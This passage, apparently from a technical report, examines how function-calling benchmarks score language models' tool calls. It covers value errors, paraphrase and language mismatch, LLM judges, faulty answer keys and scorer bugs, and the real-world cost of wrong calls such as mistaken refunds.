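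Maninger and colleagues found only a weak link between a model's size and its performance. When the endpoint was supplied, Code Llama 70B scored 72% with constraints, while GPT-4o scored 59% without them. But all the models they tested date from 2024 or earlier. Newer models probably remember more endpoints and make fewer format errors, so wrong values would account for a larger share of their failures.

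The number of value errors also depends on which values a benchmark contains. Greenstein and colleagues point out that training and test sets tend to repeat a few popular values, such as Apple's stock ticker or the US dollar. They suspect that a model that can turn "Apple" into "AAPL" would fail on less familiar companies. Models trained on two other datasets scored 46.8% and 48.8% on Greenstein and colleagues' more varied requests. The same models had scored at least 63% on each other's data or, in one case, on the same outside test. The drop fits the suspicion but doesn't prove it, because the more varied dataset also includes functions chosen to be easily confused with the right one.

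Some apparent value errors may not be the model's fault. When Yu and colleagues ran BFCL requests with the right function supplied, the best frontier model, Claude Opus 4.7, matched the reference in 63.8% of cases. Qwen3-8B, a far smaller model, matched it in 76.4% after training on other BFCL examples. It probably scored higher because it had learned how BFCL's reference answers write values and which optional parameters they usually fill in, not because it understood the requests better.

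## When differently written values count as the same

If Qwen3-8B did beat Claude Opus 4.7 by learning the style of BFCL's reference answers, the scorer was rejecting some values that had the right meaning but different wording. Four pairs show how this can happen:

| Reference value | Model's value | Would a service treat them alike? |
|---|---|---|
| `"New York City"` | `"NYC"` | A weather service probably would. A flight search that takes three-letter city codes would accept only "NYC". |
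| `"2026-12-04"` | `"04/12/2026"` | Only if it accepts both formats and reads the day before the month |
| `"Your refund is on its way."` | `"We have sent your refund."` | Yes, if the text is a message to a customer |
| `5400` | `"5400"` | Not if it has a strict validator, which rejects text where the schema requires a number |

A person would say the two values in each pair mean the same thing, but whether they have the same effect depends on the service. Much of the disagreement about scoring comes from different assumptions about what services accept.

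Scorers disagree about whether to accept a number sent as text. BFCL's checker rejects it. Zhu and colleagues used a language model to judge some of BFCL's parallel calls, and told it to follow BFCL's standards but to allow text in place of a number where the meaning fits. Greenstein and colleagues told their judge to treat "NYC" and "New York" as equal, and to consider whether both calls would give the user the same result.

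Identifiers and amounts have to be exactly right. *Switchcraft* (Agarwal, Namyar and colleagues, 2026), a paper on choosing the cheapest model that can handle a request, describes a user who wants to buy 150 shares. Writing 1500 makes the purchase ten times as large, and writing "Sell" instead of "Buy" reverses it. Similarly, if a refund is meant for order 8812, writing 8821 sends it to the wrong customer, even though the numbers look alike. Free text, such as a search query or a message, can be worded well in many ways.

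Place names are harder to classify. Agarwal and colleagues would accept "IL" for "Illinois" and "CHI" for "Chicago" in a call that calculates sales tax. The state code seems safe, but a tax service may well not recognise "CHI".

### The Arabic study

Ersoy, Altinisik and colleagues (2025), in *Tool Calling for Arabic LLMs*, counted how often apparent value errors were only differences in wording. They fine-tuned Fanar, an Arabic model with 9 billion parameters, in five ways and tested each version on Arabic and English requests. Their scorer ignored differences in capital letters, extra spaces, and the format of dates and numbers. They then sorted a sample of the remaining errors:

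| Error | All (249) | Arabic requests (162) | English requests (87) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase of the reference value | 50.2% | 37.7% | 73.6% |
| Value in a different language | 38.2% | 53.1% | 10.3% |
| Wrong value | 6.8% | 4.9% | 10.3% |
| Request lacks information from earlier in the conversation | 4.8% | 4.3% | 5.7% |

The researchers drew the 249 cases at random from 7,211 errors across all five experiments. Given the sample size, the true share of wrong values among the 7,211 is probably between 4% and 11%. But all 7,211 errors come from versions of one model answering the same test requests, and they include only calls to the right function. The 6.8% is therefore a share of argument errors and doesn't measure how often the model chose the wrong function or failed to make a call.

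The choice of functions also made paraphrases likely. About a fifth of the test requests that needed a call were for a function that answers questions about Islam, and the model had to pass on the user's question unchanged. Writing "Could you tell me what Islam is?" instead of "What is Islam?" counted as an error. Paraphrases made up 82.7% of the errors for this function. A shop whose functions mostly take order numbers and amounts would see far fewer paraphrases.

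Not every paraphrase is harmless. The test set also has a text-to-speech function, and if a user asks for a recording of a particular sentence and the model rewords it, the recording is wrong. Another function adds vowel marks to Arabic text, so giving it an English translation would be useless. Ersoy and colleagues don't separate these cases from harmless ones, so their study doesn't show that the scorer was wrong about half of the errors.

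Training on examples for particular functions almost eliminated the problem. For Arabic questions about Islam, the share of fully correct calls rose from 49% to 99%. Some of that improvement came from the model no longer failing to call the function, but it had evidently also learned to copy the question exactly.

### A judge that compares meanings

If exact comparison rejects good paraphrases, a language model could judge whether two values mean the same thing. *PluginEval*, published in August 2026, makes the most detailed case for using an LLM judge. Its 3,000 Chinese requests cover 63 tools. Of the requests, 2,500 need at least one call and 500 are meant to prompt a call that the model shouldn't make.

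The judge, GPT-5.2, receives the user's request, the model's calls and reference calls that people have checked. It can use the request to interpret the reference, but it can't add requirements of its own or accept a call just because it looks plausible. It works in three steps:

1. **Align the functions.** The judge pairs calls whose functions have exactly the same name. A function that appears on only one side is a selection error.
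2. **Filter the arguments.** If either call in a pair has no arguments, the judge skips the pair.
3. **Compare the meanings.** For each remaining pair, the judge decides whether the arguments are equivalent and gives a short reason.

In the last step, the judge accepts aliases, other formats and equivalent numbers or types. It is strict about time, so a range of dates doesn't match a single date. Accepting equivalent types works for a service that converts them itself, but the judge would also pass `amount_cents="5400"`, which the shop's validator rejects.

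Skipping calls without arguments could hide serious mistakes. Suppose the shop had a function `list_refunds(order_id)` whose only parameter was optional. A customer asks about order 8812, and the model calls `list_refunds()`, which returns every refund the shop has made. The judge would skip this pair, so it would never compare the missing order number with the reference. *PluginEval* excludes cases from its totals when both sides are empty, but doesn't explain how it counts a request when only one side is empty.

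The judge's verdicts feed into the error classes described earlier: missed calls, parameter errors and unnecessary calls. The results for the five models were:

| Model | Fully correct | Missed call | Parameter error | Parameter errors about time | Unnecessary call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 67.6% | 14.0% | 18.5% | 9.4% | 29.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65.0% | 17.7% | 17.4% | 9.0% | 18.6% |
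| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 62.9% | 18.3% | 18.8% | 9.5% | 28.9% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 54.8% | 24.3% | 20.9% | 10.4% | 24.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 49.2% | 33.7% | 17.1% | 8.0% | 33.2% |

The last column is a share of the requests that needed no call, and the other columns are shares of the requests that needed one. The parameter errors include errors about time.

Even when the judge accepted differences in wording, the models made parameter errors in 17% to 21% of requests. Paraphrasing therefore can't explain all the value errors in other benchmarks, whatever its share in the Arabic study. About half of the parameter errors concerned time. Parameter error rates varied little between models, but the number of missed calls varied a lot, so GPT-5.4 came last despite having the fewest parameter errors.

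These percentages depend heavily on the mix of requests. When the researchers raised the share of easy requests from 40% to 60%, the models' success rates rose by 15 to 21 percentage points.

To test the judge, three people reviewed 300 of its verdicts:

| Judge's verdict | Cases | Reviewers who confirmed it, by share of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100 | 95%, 99%, 95% |
| Missed call | 50 | 100%, 100%, 100% |
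| Unnecessary call | 50 | 100%, 100%, 100% |
| Parameter error | 100 | 93%, 92%, 88% |

Reviewers agreed with the judge on between 94% and 97% of cases overall, but a third of the cases were missed or unnecessary calls, which a simple program could find by comparing function names. On the 200 cases where the judge had to compare meanings, agreement was between 91.5% and 95.5%. The reviewers were also checking the judge's existing verdicts, which may have made them more inclined to agree.

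This is good evidence that the judge usually agrees with people about whether two values mean the same thing. It doesn't show that the service would treat those values alike, because the reviewers checked the verdicts against the reference calls and did not run the models' calls.

### When the meaning is right but the language is wrong

Suppose a customer writes in Spanish, "Añade pan sin gluten a mi pedido" ("Add gluten-free bread to my order"). The model calls `add_item(item="gluten-free bread")`. An evaluator who compares meanings would accept this value, but a shop that looks up products by their Spanish names would find nothing.

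Chauhan, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *When the API Speaks the Wrong Language*, call this argument language mismatch. It occurs when the function and the parameter names are right but a value is in a different language from the reference value. The researchers, who work at Amazon, translated BFCL into several languages and scored each turn of a conversation on five measures. The results below are for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on Spanish requests, before any further training:

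| Measure | What the model has to get right | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Tool invocation detection (TID) | Whether to make a call | 99.6% |
| Tool selection accuracy (TSA) | The function | 91.5% |
| Argument completion accuracy (ACA) | The names of all required parameters | 91.5% |
| Argument language consistency (ALC) | The language of all required text values | 52.3% |
| Function call match (FCM) | The whole call, including the values | 32.3% |

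A turn must pass each measure to count towards the next, so the scores can only fall. The largest drop, 39 points, comes when the scorer checks the language. The last measure combines exact matching with a test of similar meaning, so Chauhan and colleagues also accept paraphrases if they are in the right language.

The paper underestimates how many of this model's failures come from language. Its formula uses the gap between the last two measures, but that gap consists of turns where the language was right and something else was wrong. The turns that failed because of language are in the gap before it:

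```
Published: (ALC − FCM) / (100 − FCM) = (52.34 − 32.34) / 67.66 = 29.6%
Corrected: (ACA − ALC) / (100 − FCM) = (91.48 − 52.34) / 67.66 = 57.8%
```

The correction also reverses a trend in the paper's figures, where language's share of the remaining failures rose to 47% after one kind of reinforcement learning. With the corrected formula, the share fell from 58% to 36%, as one would expect from training designed to fix the language.

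The problem is less common in ordinary use than these figures suggest, because the researchers kept only 832 of about 5,000 turns, choosing those where translation had changed a value or an untrained model had used the wrong language. Most of the errors were in free text. On a second set of test requests, the model used the right language for 92% of values from a fixed list but only 49% of free-text values.

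Telling the model to keep the user's language raised language consistency from 52.3% to 59.9%. Fine-tuning on Spanish examples raised it to 79.1% and increased the share of fully correct calls from 32.3% to 67.4%.

The study compares calls with reference calls and doesn't measure how often calls to a real service would fail. For example, when a user asks for a flight "para mañana" ("for tomorrow"), the study counts `date="mañana"` as correct because the value is in the user's language. A real booking system would probably reject both "mañana" and "tomorrow" and ask for a calendar date.

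### The opposite convention

*Lost in Execution* (Luo, Kutralingam and colleagues, 2026) makes the reverse assumption about what a service accepts. It translates BFCL requests into Chinese, Hindi and Igbo but leaves the functions and reference values in English, so a value written in Chinese counts as an error even when the request is in Chinese.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* that GPT-5's error rate rose from 13.5% in English to 28.5% in Chinese, and Qwen3-Next-80B's from 5.5% to 46.5%. Luo and colleagues found that most of the values in the wrong language still had the right meaning, so the models had evidently understood the requests. When they translated a request but left its key terms in English, several models made fewer errors, and some did as well as on the English original.

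Having the model translate its values into English afterwards helped, but it still performed worse than on English requests. A translated value could have the right meaning and still differ from the reference, for example by using a synonym. Luo and colleagues argue that strict matching reflects whether a call can run without further help. That is plausible for a product code, but many search services would handle a synonym, so some of the remaining errors probably come from the scorer.

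"Gluten-free bread" would count as correct in one of the two studies and as an error in the other. It is correct if the shop expects English, but wrong if the shop expects the customer's language. A judge that sees only the request and two values with the same meaning can't tell which language the shop expects. The developer has to state the expected language in the schema or its descriptions, where both the model and the scorer can use it.

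### Four ways to compare values

**A list of accepted values**, as in BFCL's AST matching, is easy to inspect and always gives the same result, but whoever writes the list has to think of every acceptable answer. In *On the Robustness of Agentic Function Calling*, Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor (2025) used a language model to reword BFCL requests without changing their meaning. In one request for humidity, "Miami,Florida" became "Miami,FL". The list for that parameter contained "Miami", "Miami, Florida" and "FL", so a model that wrote "Miami, FL" failed, although "FL" alone, which means the whole state, would have passed. The researchers attribute most of the errors on the reworded requests to incomplete lists.

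**Normalisation** converts both values to a standard form before comparing them. Agarwal and colleagues wrote a checker that treats "15 June" and "15th June" as equal, ignores the order of items in a list, and accepts a missing parameter if its documented default matches the reference. For multi-word text, it also accepts a value if a small language model scores its similarity to the reference at 0.85 or higher.

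These rules need no list of alternatives for each request, but they can accept wrong values:

- The checker treats `1990-05-15T00:00:00` and `1990-05-15T00:00:00Z` as the same moment. The "Z" means UTC, and a service might read the version without it as local time.
- Ignoring the order is right for search keywords. It would be wrong for a pair of coordinates or the stops on a delivery route.
- "Refund for order 8812" and "Refund for order 8821" are almost identical as text, so a similarity score could easily miss the difference.

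**A judge** can recognise paraphrases that no list or formatting rule would cover. Agarwal and colleagues tried one and rejected it because it was expensive, gave inconsistent verdicts and often passed calls with subtly wrong values, though they don't say how often. In *PluginEval*'s human review, people agreed with the judge on parameter errors nine times out of ten. That is more encouraging, but a judge with that level of agreement is still a poor way to check an order number.

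**A rule for each parameter** lets a benchmark combine the other three. Chauhan and colleagues used a similar approach when translating their data, changing text that came from the user but leaving identifiers, fixed options and required formats as they were. A scorer could make the same distinctions. Someone has to write the rules, but a function with five parameters needs only five, however many requests the benchmark contains.

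### Choosing a rule for each part of the refund

Suppose the shop adds two optional parameters to its refund function: `collect_on`, the day a courier picks up the damaged item, and `note`, a message to the customer. The correct call might be:

```
refund(order_id="8812", amount_cents=5400, reason="damaged",
       collect_on="2026-12-04",
       note="We have refunded $54 for your scratched lamp.")
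```

Each parameter needs a different amount of flexibility:

| Parameter | Suitable comparison | Should pass | Should fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| `order_id` | Exact text | `"8812"` | `"8821"` |
| `amount_cents` | Exact number and type | `5400` | `54`, `"5400"` |
| `reason` | Exact match with an allowed value | `"damaged"` | `"scratched"`, `"late"` |
| `collect_on` | Normalisation, for formats that the shop accepts | `"2026-12-04"` | `"2026-12-05"` |
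| `note` | Judge, plus fixed checks on the amount and language | `"Your $54 refund for the scratched lamp is complete."` | `"We have refunded $45 for your scratched lamp."` |

A short list of accepted values still works for the amount in a full refund request, because the shop's rules allow only two ways to make that request.

The scorer should run the exact comparisons first and give the judge only the note. A judge that sees the whole call might overlook two swapped digits in the order number because everything else looks right. Running the exact comparisons first also means paying for fewer judgements.

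Developers with a test copy of the service can check the rules themselves. If they aren't sure whether the shop accepts "04/12/2026", they can send one refund request in each date format and compare the collection dates in the records. For functions that only look things up, they can compare the replies.

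## How often the scorers are wrong

Even with a sensible rule for each parameter, a benchmark can mark a correct refund call as wrong because its reference call contains a mistake or its scoring code has a bug. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026), three experts reviewed 496 runs on four benchmarks and disagreed with 92 of the official verdicts (18.5%).

| Benchmark | Main scoring method | Model tested | Runs reviewed | Disputed verdicts | Share |
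|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench Retail | Final database, checks on the reply | Kimi-K2.6 | 112 | 11 | 9.8% |
| MCP-Atlas | LLM judge | MiniMax-M2.7 | 89 | 12 | 13.5% |
| BFCL v4 | AST matching, final state | MiniMax-M2.7 | 200 | 40 | 20.0% |
| LiveMCPBench | LLM judge | MiniMax-M2.7 | 95 | 29 | 30.5% |

MCP-Atlas and LiveMCPBench both give a model tools from many servers that use the Model Context Protocol. In MCP-Atlas, the judge checks how many reference claims the model's work covers. In LiveMCPBench, the judge reads the calls and the final answer and decides whether the task succeeded.

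The experts read each request, the calls and their results, the changes to the records and the final reply. They passed a run if it achieved what the user wanted. The work took 89 hours, or an average of 10.8 minutes per run. If all three experts read every run, each spent less than four minutes on it, which is a short time to review a conversation with many calls.

The researchers tested only one model on each benchmark, so the table is a poor guide to which benchmark has the best scorer. A model that makes unusual but valid calls will expose more faults in a strict scorer than one that makes the expected calls.

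### Mistakes in the answer key

In one τ²-Bench task, a customer cancels two flight reservations and asks what the other upcoming flights cost in total. The agent made all five expected calls, left the database in the expected state, and correctly answered $708, the sum of the two remaining reservations ($402 and $306). The benchmark still failed the run because it checks the reply for "1628", a total that includes the reservations the customer wanted to cancel. This is a false negative, a correct result that the scorer marks as failed.

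Vaghasiya and colleagues list this task under τ²-Bench Retail, although it concerns flights. The retail domain has 114 tasks, according to *Generated Evaluation Suites as Diversity-Driven Search for Real Agent Regressions* (2026), so the 112 runs in the table are probably retail runs and the example may come from elsewhere. The answer key is wrong in either case, but mislabelling the main example lowers confidence in the audit's other records.

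Researchers at Amazon had already found similar mistakes in the original τ-bench. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a retail task whose reference solution exchanges an item for the identical item, which the shop's policy forbids. In an airline task, the reference solution sends a customer a $150 certificate for a delayed flight. The policy allows this only after the customer changes or cancels the booking, and this customer wants to do neither. An agent that followed the policy would fail both tasks.

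The airline tasks have particularly many faults. Princeton University's HAL leaderboard *τ-bench (airline, original)* lists known problems with 24 of the 50 tasks, and its *τ-bench (airline, clean)* uses only the other 26. Some of the excluded tasks are impossible because they refer to dates in the past. The original leaderboard's page links to Cuadron and colleagues' paper, so its count probably isn't independent of their audit.

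The maintainers have corrected some of these tasks. When they announced τ³-Bench, an extended version, Barres and colleagues said they had fixed wrong expected actions, resolved ambiguities and tightened the scoring in the airline, retail and telecom domains. They credited Amazon's audit in particular, and outside contributors including Anthropic. The announcement came before the July 2026 audit. Vaghasiya and colleagues don't say which version of τ²-Bench they tested, so some of the errors they found may already be fixed.

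Conversations written by people can have faulty reference calls too. Agarwal and colleagues corrected 71 of the reference calls (14%) in ConFETTI, a set of 506 function-calling turns. In one, the user asks for the balance of a savings account, but the reference contains the checking account number. In another, the user wants an appointment at 4:20 pm Eastern time, but the reference books 09:20 UTC instead of 20:20.

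At least 14 of the 71 references used the wrong function and at least 28 had a wrong value, so a faulty answer key can create false structural and value errors. Agarwal and colleagues also edited the conversation in 86 entries, nearly always because the reference used a year that the user hadn't mentioned. In total, they changed 138 entries, or 27%.

The true number of errors may be higher, because the human reviewer saw only the entries that GPT-5 had flagged as suspicious. GPT-5 also proposed the corrections, which could favour OpenAI's models, although Alibaba's Qwen-3.5-9B scored highest of any single model on the 52 ConFETTI entries in the test set.

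### Checks that reject correct work

The audit's evidence on BFCL comes mainly from multi-turn tasks, which use state-based scoring. Vaghasiya and colleagues describe 50 such tasks in detail. BFCL marked 25 of them as failed, 20 because the states didn't match.

In some of the 20 failures, the agent had left out a required action. In others, the records differed only in punctuation or in a field unrelated to the task, or the run ended before the agent could correct an earlier mistake. The paper doesn't report how many of the failures were real.

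The 200 BFCL runs in the audit may all be multi-turn, since BFCL has exactly 200 plain multi-turn tasks. If so, the 20% error rate doesn't apply to the single calls that BFCL scores by AST matching. Agarwal and colleagues provide better evidence on those. They scored the same outputs from GPT-5.3-chat with BFCL's checker and with their own, more tolerant one:

| Dataset | Entries | BFCL's checker | Their checker | Accepted only by theirs | Accepted only by BFCL's |
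|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL, single-turn | 2,351 | 84.13% | 86.73% | 67 | 6 |
| Glaive | 83,814 | 43.99% | 88.46% | 37,277 | 2 |
| ConFETTI | 506 | 0% | 53.16% | 269 | 0 |
| xLAM-60K | 60,000 | 17.35% | 82.32% | 39,302 | 323 |
| Hermes | 8,940 | 59.73% | 86.49% | 2,531 | 139 |

On BFCL's own data, the checkers disagree on only 73 answers (3.1%). On the other datasets, BFCL's checker is close to useless, partly because it can't handle some common data types. For example, it doesn't recognise "object", the standard JSON Schema type for nested data. When a parameter has that type, the checker crashes and marks the answer wrong, even if it is identical to the reference.

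BFCL's checker can also reject correct answers that contain lists of lists, because its references use a list to hold alternative answers. Suppose a function finds the numbers that three lists have in common. The correct value contains all three lists, but the checker treats them as three alternatives and accepts only one of them, so the correct answer always fails.

The last two columns show how often the checkers differ, not how often either is wrong. Agarwal and colleagues tested their checker with unit tests, a manual review of random entries and an LLM judge, but they don't report how often it agreed with people. Their similarity score for text may also miss swapped digits. Still, a score of 0% on ConFETTI is clear evidence that researchers should adapt BFCL's checker before reusing it on new data.

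A small bug can have an equally large effect. In *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, Xiao and Cai (2026) examined LegalBench, whose scorer deletes full stops before it reads an amount of tax. It therefore reads $259,487.13 as 25,948,713 and rejects the answer, although the reference is $259,487 and the scorer allows a difference of about 10%. When Xiao and Cai fixed this step and rescored the models' existing answers to 96 questions against the same references, the share of accepted answers rose by more than 80 percentage points for each of three models.

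### Checks that miss failures

A scorer can also produce a false positive by passing a failed run. In Vaghasiya and colleagues' example from τ²-Bench, a customer asks to return two orders. The agent transfers the customer to a human without calling the return function, and it passes because the benchmark checks for an unchanged database.

This example is less clear than the one about flights. An unchanged database would be the right result if the shop's policy required the agent to hand over the case, and the paper doesn't say what the policy required. The experts judged whether the user got what they wanted, but a customer service agent sometimes has to refuse, as with the insurance customer who had used up her payment arrangements. Some of the "false positives" could therefore be correct verdicts.

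Xiao and Cai found clearer cases by writing replies and records themselves and giving them to the scorers. In one task from TheAgentCompany, a simulated workplace, an agent has to tell managers what their equipment costs and whether the budget covers it. A reply with the right cost but the wrong conclusion about the budget gets full marks. A scheduling task in WorkArena++, a benchmark for office software, allows at most one hour between requests, but its scorer accepts gaps of up to 24 hours. These tests show that a failed run could pass, but not that any agent's failed run has.

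### How judges add to the variation

LLM judges avoid some of these problems because they can recognise a correct answer in an unexpected form. But Vaghasiya and colleagues report that judges can also accept an agent's claim that it has finished, or assess only the final answer and ignore whether the calls support it. They don't give examples of individual wrong verdicts on MCP-Atlas or LiveMCPBench, or say how many of the 41 disputed verdicts on those benchmarks were false negatives.

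They describe LiveMCPBench's scoring in more detail. For every task, its default software calls a language model twice:

1. The model reads the task and writes a list of key points that a successful run should meet.
2. A judge compares the agent's calls and final answer with these points and returns success or failure.

People wrote a list of steps for each task, but the software uses that list only if the first call fails. The judge can therefore apply different criteria each time and can also reach different verdicts on the same criteria. The default judge is GPT-4.1 mini, a weaker model than LiveMCPBench recommends.

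Vaghasiya and colleagues ran the same model on the 95 tasks 23 times. Scores ranged from 57.9% (55 tasks) to 76.8% (73 tasks), with a mean of 69.4% and a standard deviation of 5.4 percentage points. With that much variation, a ten-point gap between two models that each ran once could easily be due to chance.

Some of this variation comes from the agent rather than the judge. The agent started again in each of the 23 runs and could make different calls, so some verdicts rightly changed because its behaviour had changed. Some BFCL verdicts also changed between reruns in *CAREFUL-Bench*, even though a fixed program did the scoring. Vaghasiya and colleagues acknowledge both sources of variation in their results, although they attribute the spread "solely to evaluation stochasticity" in their methods section.

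To separate the causes of variation in scores, researchers could save one set of runs and score it repeatedly. Using the same key points each time would measure the judge's inconsistency. Using new key points each time would add the effect of changing criteria. Any further variation in complete reruns would come from the agent or the servers.

If every task had the same 69.4% chance of passing, independently of the others, the standard deviation would be about 4.7 points. It would be smaller if some tasks always passed or always failed. A value of 5.4 therefore suggests that most tasks had very unstable results, or that something affected many tasks in the same run, such as a server fault.

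Judges and fixed checks can also disagree. In *Generated Evaluation Suites as Diversity-Driven Search for Real Agent Regressions*, a judge and a check on the final records both scored 99 conversations from generated τ²-Bench retail scenarios. They agreed on 74%, but Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was only 0.09 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Some of the disagreement may be legitimate, since a judge can consider parts of the conversation that don't affect the records.

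### What wrong verdicts do to a score

False negatives lower a score and false positives raise it, so they partly cancel out. Of the 11 disputed verdicts on τ²-Bench, eight were false negatives and three were false positives:

```
corrected successes = official successes + 8 − 3
                    = official successes + 5

change in the score = 5 / 112 = 4.5 percentage points
wrong verdicts      = 11 / 112 = 9.8%
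```

If the benchmark passed 80 of the 112 runs, the official score would be 71.4% and the corrected score would be 85 of 112, or 75.9%. The individual verdicts would be less reliable than this small change suggests. Eight of the 32 runs marked as failures would actually be successes, so a developer who studied the failures to improve the agent would waste a quarter of the effort.

The same calculation isn't possible for the other three benchmarks, because the audit doesn't divide their disputed verdicts into false negatives and false positives. If all 40 disputed verdicts on BFCL were false negatives, the official score would be 20 points too low. If half were false positives, the errors would cancel out and the score would be right, even though one verdict in five was wrong.

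Faulty tasks also limit how high a score can go. If the eight false negatives came from tasks that fail every correct answer, a perfect agent would score at most 104 of 112, or 92.9%. Cuadron and colleagues similarly argue that faulty tasks in τ-bench hide differences between strong models.

Many wrong verdicts can leave a ranking unchanged if they affect every model equally, but the ranking can change if the scorer marks more of one model's correct answers wrong than another's.

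### A second review by the same researchers

Bhat, Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Forethought*, report such a change. Forethought is a system that uses small fine-tuned models to plan a language model's calls and checks each step. Reviewers looked at failed runs on BFCL v4's plain multi-turn tasks and restored those they considered correct:

| System | Official score | After review | Gain |
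|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 alone | 77.0% | 85.5% | 8.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 with Forethought | 73.0% | 91.5% | 18.5 |
| Kimi-K2.6 alone | 70.0% | 75.0% | 5.0 |
| Kimi-K2.6 with Forethought | 70.5% | 89.0% | 18.5 |

Haiku with Forethought trails Opus on the official score but leads it after the review. This result isn't independent support for the audit, because *Forethought* shares three of the audit's four authors, cites the audit, and reports the same number of annotators and the same 89 hours of work.

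Those 89 hours seem too few for the amount of material. The 20 systems in *Forethought* had about 1,740 failed runs on these tasks, in addition to the 496 runs in the audit. Reviewing all of them in that time would leave less than two and a half minutes per run, so either the reviews were very quick or the figure covers only part of the work.

The review also favoured the researchers' own system, Forethought, whose six versions gained an average of 18.8 points, compared with 11.8 for the eight models on their own. The reviewers overturned 37 of the 59 failures by Kimi with Forethought but only 10 of the 60 by Kimi alone. There could be a good reason for this, because Forethought often makes extra preparatory calls, such as looking up an airport code before booking a flight, and a strict scorer can fail a correct answer because of them. But Bhat and colleagues don't claim that the annotators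 were independent of the system's developers, and nobody has independently checked the new verdicts. They treat the official scores as their main results because the review raised every system's score and changed the order of some systems.

Some of their explanations are also doubtful. In one example, the agent checked its login status and then posted a tweet with the expected file names and hashtag. Bhat and colleagues say the scorer penalised the extra check. According to Agarwal and colleagues, however, BFCL compares the final state and tests whether the model's results include those of the reference calls. An extra check wouldn't affect either, so something else probably caused the failure, perhaps the exact wording of the tweet.

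Reviewing only the runs marked as failures can raise a score but never lower it, because the review can't find false positives. *Forethought* describes the audit's work on BFCL as an inspection of "failing cases". If that is accurate, all 40 disputed BFCL verdicts were false negatives, and the audit would have missed any incorrect runs that BFCL had marked as passing.

### Tool-Veritas, the proposed replacement

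Vaghasiya and colleagues offer their own benchmark, Tool-Veritas. It first uses fixed checks to see whether the agent made the required changes, such as adding a calendar event or updating a record. An LLM judge then assesses only what the records can't show, such as whether the agent explained the result properly, and it can't overrule a failed check. If a call returns an error, the agent gets a limited chance to correct it, and the benchmark records success on the first attempt separately from success after a repair.

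The researchers tested six models on 70 tasks and compared the scorer's verdicts with experts' verdicts. The two agreed on 401 of 420 runs, or 95.5%. All 19 disagreements were false negatives.

This agreement rate is higher than on any of the four audited benchmarks, but the tasks and most of the models were different. Tool-Veritas's tasks may be easier to score. Its creators also had a stake in the result, though they don't present it as a controlled comparison.

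Tool-Veritas isn't clearly better at measuring the overall success rate, either. It passed 346 runs and the experts passed 365, so its score was 4.5 percentage points too low, the same as in the τ²-Bench audit. A smaller share of its verdicts were wrong, but in all 19 of those it failed a run that the experts passed, so the errors didn't cancel out. At least 17 of them came from the fixed checks, since the judge rejected only two runs that had passed those checks.

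The errors also affected some models more than others:

| Model | Passed by Tool-Veritas | Passed by experts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66 of 70 | 66 of 70 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 62 | 66 |
| GLM-5 | 62 | 64 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 61 | 64 |
| GPT-4o mini | 58 | 64 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37 | 41 |

The experts judged Sonnet 4.6 and MiniMax-M3 equally successful, but Tool-Veritas put Sonnet four tasks ahead. It also ranked GPT-4o mini below GLM-5 and Kimi-K2.6, although the experts passed the same number of runs for all three. A fairer test of Tool-Veritas's method would apply it to the runs from the four audited benchmarks and have experts with no stake in the outcome judge the results.

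## What a wrong call costs on a real service

Even a scorer that never made a mistake would count a refund call that the shop rejects and a call that pays out far too much as equally wrong. Suppose two models each handle 100 requests for a $54 refund, all on orders that cost $400, and each gets 95 right. The first model misnames a parameter five times, and the shop's validator rejects those calls. The second leaves out the amount five times, and the shop refunds the whole order each time:

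| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 95% | 95% |
| Paid out in the five wrong cases | $0 | $2,000 |
| Owed to those five customers | $270 | $270 |
| Overpaid | $0 | $1,730 |

The first model leaves five customers waiting for their money, but it gets an error message each time and can try again. The second model and the shop get no sign that anything went wrong, and a customer who receives $346 too much has little reason to report it.

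### Whether every error should count the same

Equal counting is simple because nobody has to decide how many wrong dates are as bad as one deleted file, and it lets researchers compare models across very different services. It also keeps prices from affecting the score. Leaving out the amount costs $26 on the $80 lamp and $346 on a $400 order, so a score in dollars would depend on which invented orders were in the benchmark.

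Even the narrower question of whether an action can be undone is hard to settle. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) sorted 536 tools into five classes, from read-only to irreversible. Sufi then reviewed a sample and rated 148 tools. Only 75 ratings matched the original labels, and 67 were more severe. This shows how far two readings of the same rules can differ, although the review was not an independent test because Sufi approved AI suggestions for most of the tools.

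Measuring the severity of errors reveals differences between models that accuracy misses. Wang (2026), in *ERRORQUAKE*, scored the answers of 21 open-weight models to 10,000 questions and found that models with the same accuracy differed substantially in how serious their errors were. Three people rated 519 of the answers, and the reliability of their combined ratings was 0.85, where 1 is perfect. People can therefore rate the severity of errors in written answers fairly consistently, but Wang didn't test tool calls.

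A public leaderboard probably has to count errors equally, because it has no real losses to measure. A shop can measure its losses, so it can multiply the number of errors of each kind by what that kind costs on its own orders, and nobody else has to agree with the amounts.

Counting only actual losses would be too lenient, because a careless call can turn out to be right. *From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that refunds a duplicate charge. The agent may choose the right function, charge and amount without checking that the charge is a duplicate. The shop loses nothing this time, but skipping the check will cost it money when the charge is genuine.

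The SafeActBench benchmark requires the agent to find the necessary evidence before it acts. On 131 single-action tasks, ten combinations of model and software succeeded between 31% and 61% of the time. Eight of the ten had scored above 90% when they only had to judge whether a proposed action should go ahead.

### What sets the cost

Waghmare and Sufi class 62% of their tools as read-only. A call to one of these tools can't send money to the wrong person, but it can still do harm if the agent shows one customer's details to another.

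For calls that change something, much depends on whether the change can be reversed. Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for exact restoration:

- someone has recorded the earlier state in full;
- whoever made the change can restore that state without another person's help;
- no outsider has seen the change or acted on it.

A refund that is too large can be harder to correct than one that is too small. If the model sends 54 cents instead of $54, the shop can send the other $53.46. If the model sends $400, the shop may need the customer's cooperation to get the extra $346 back.

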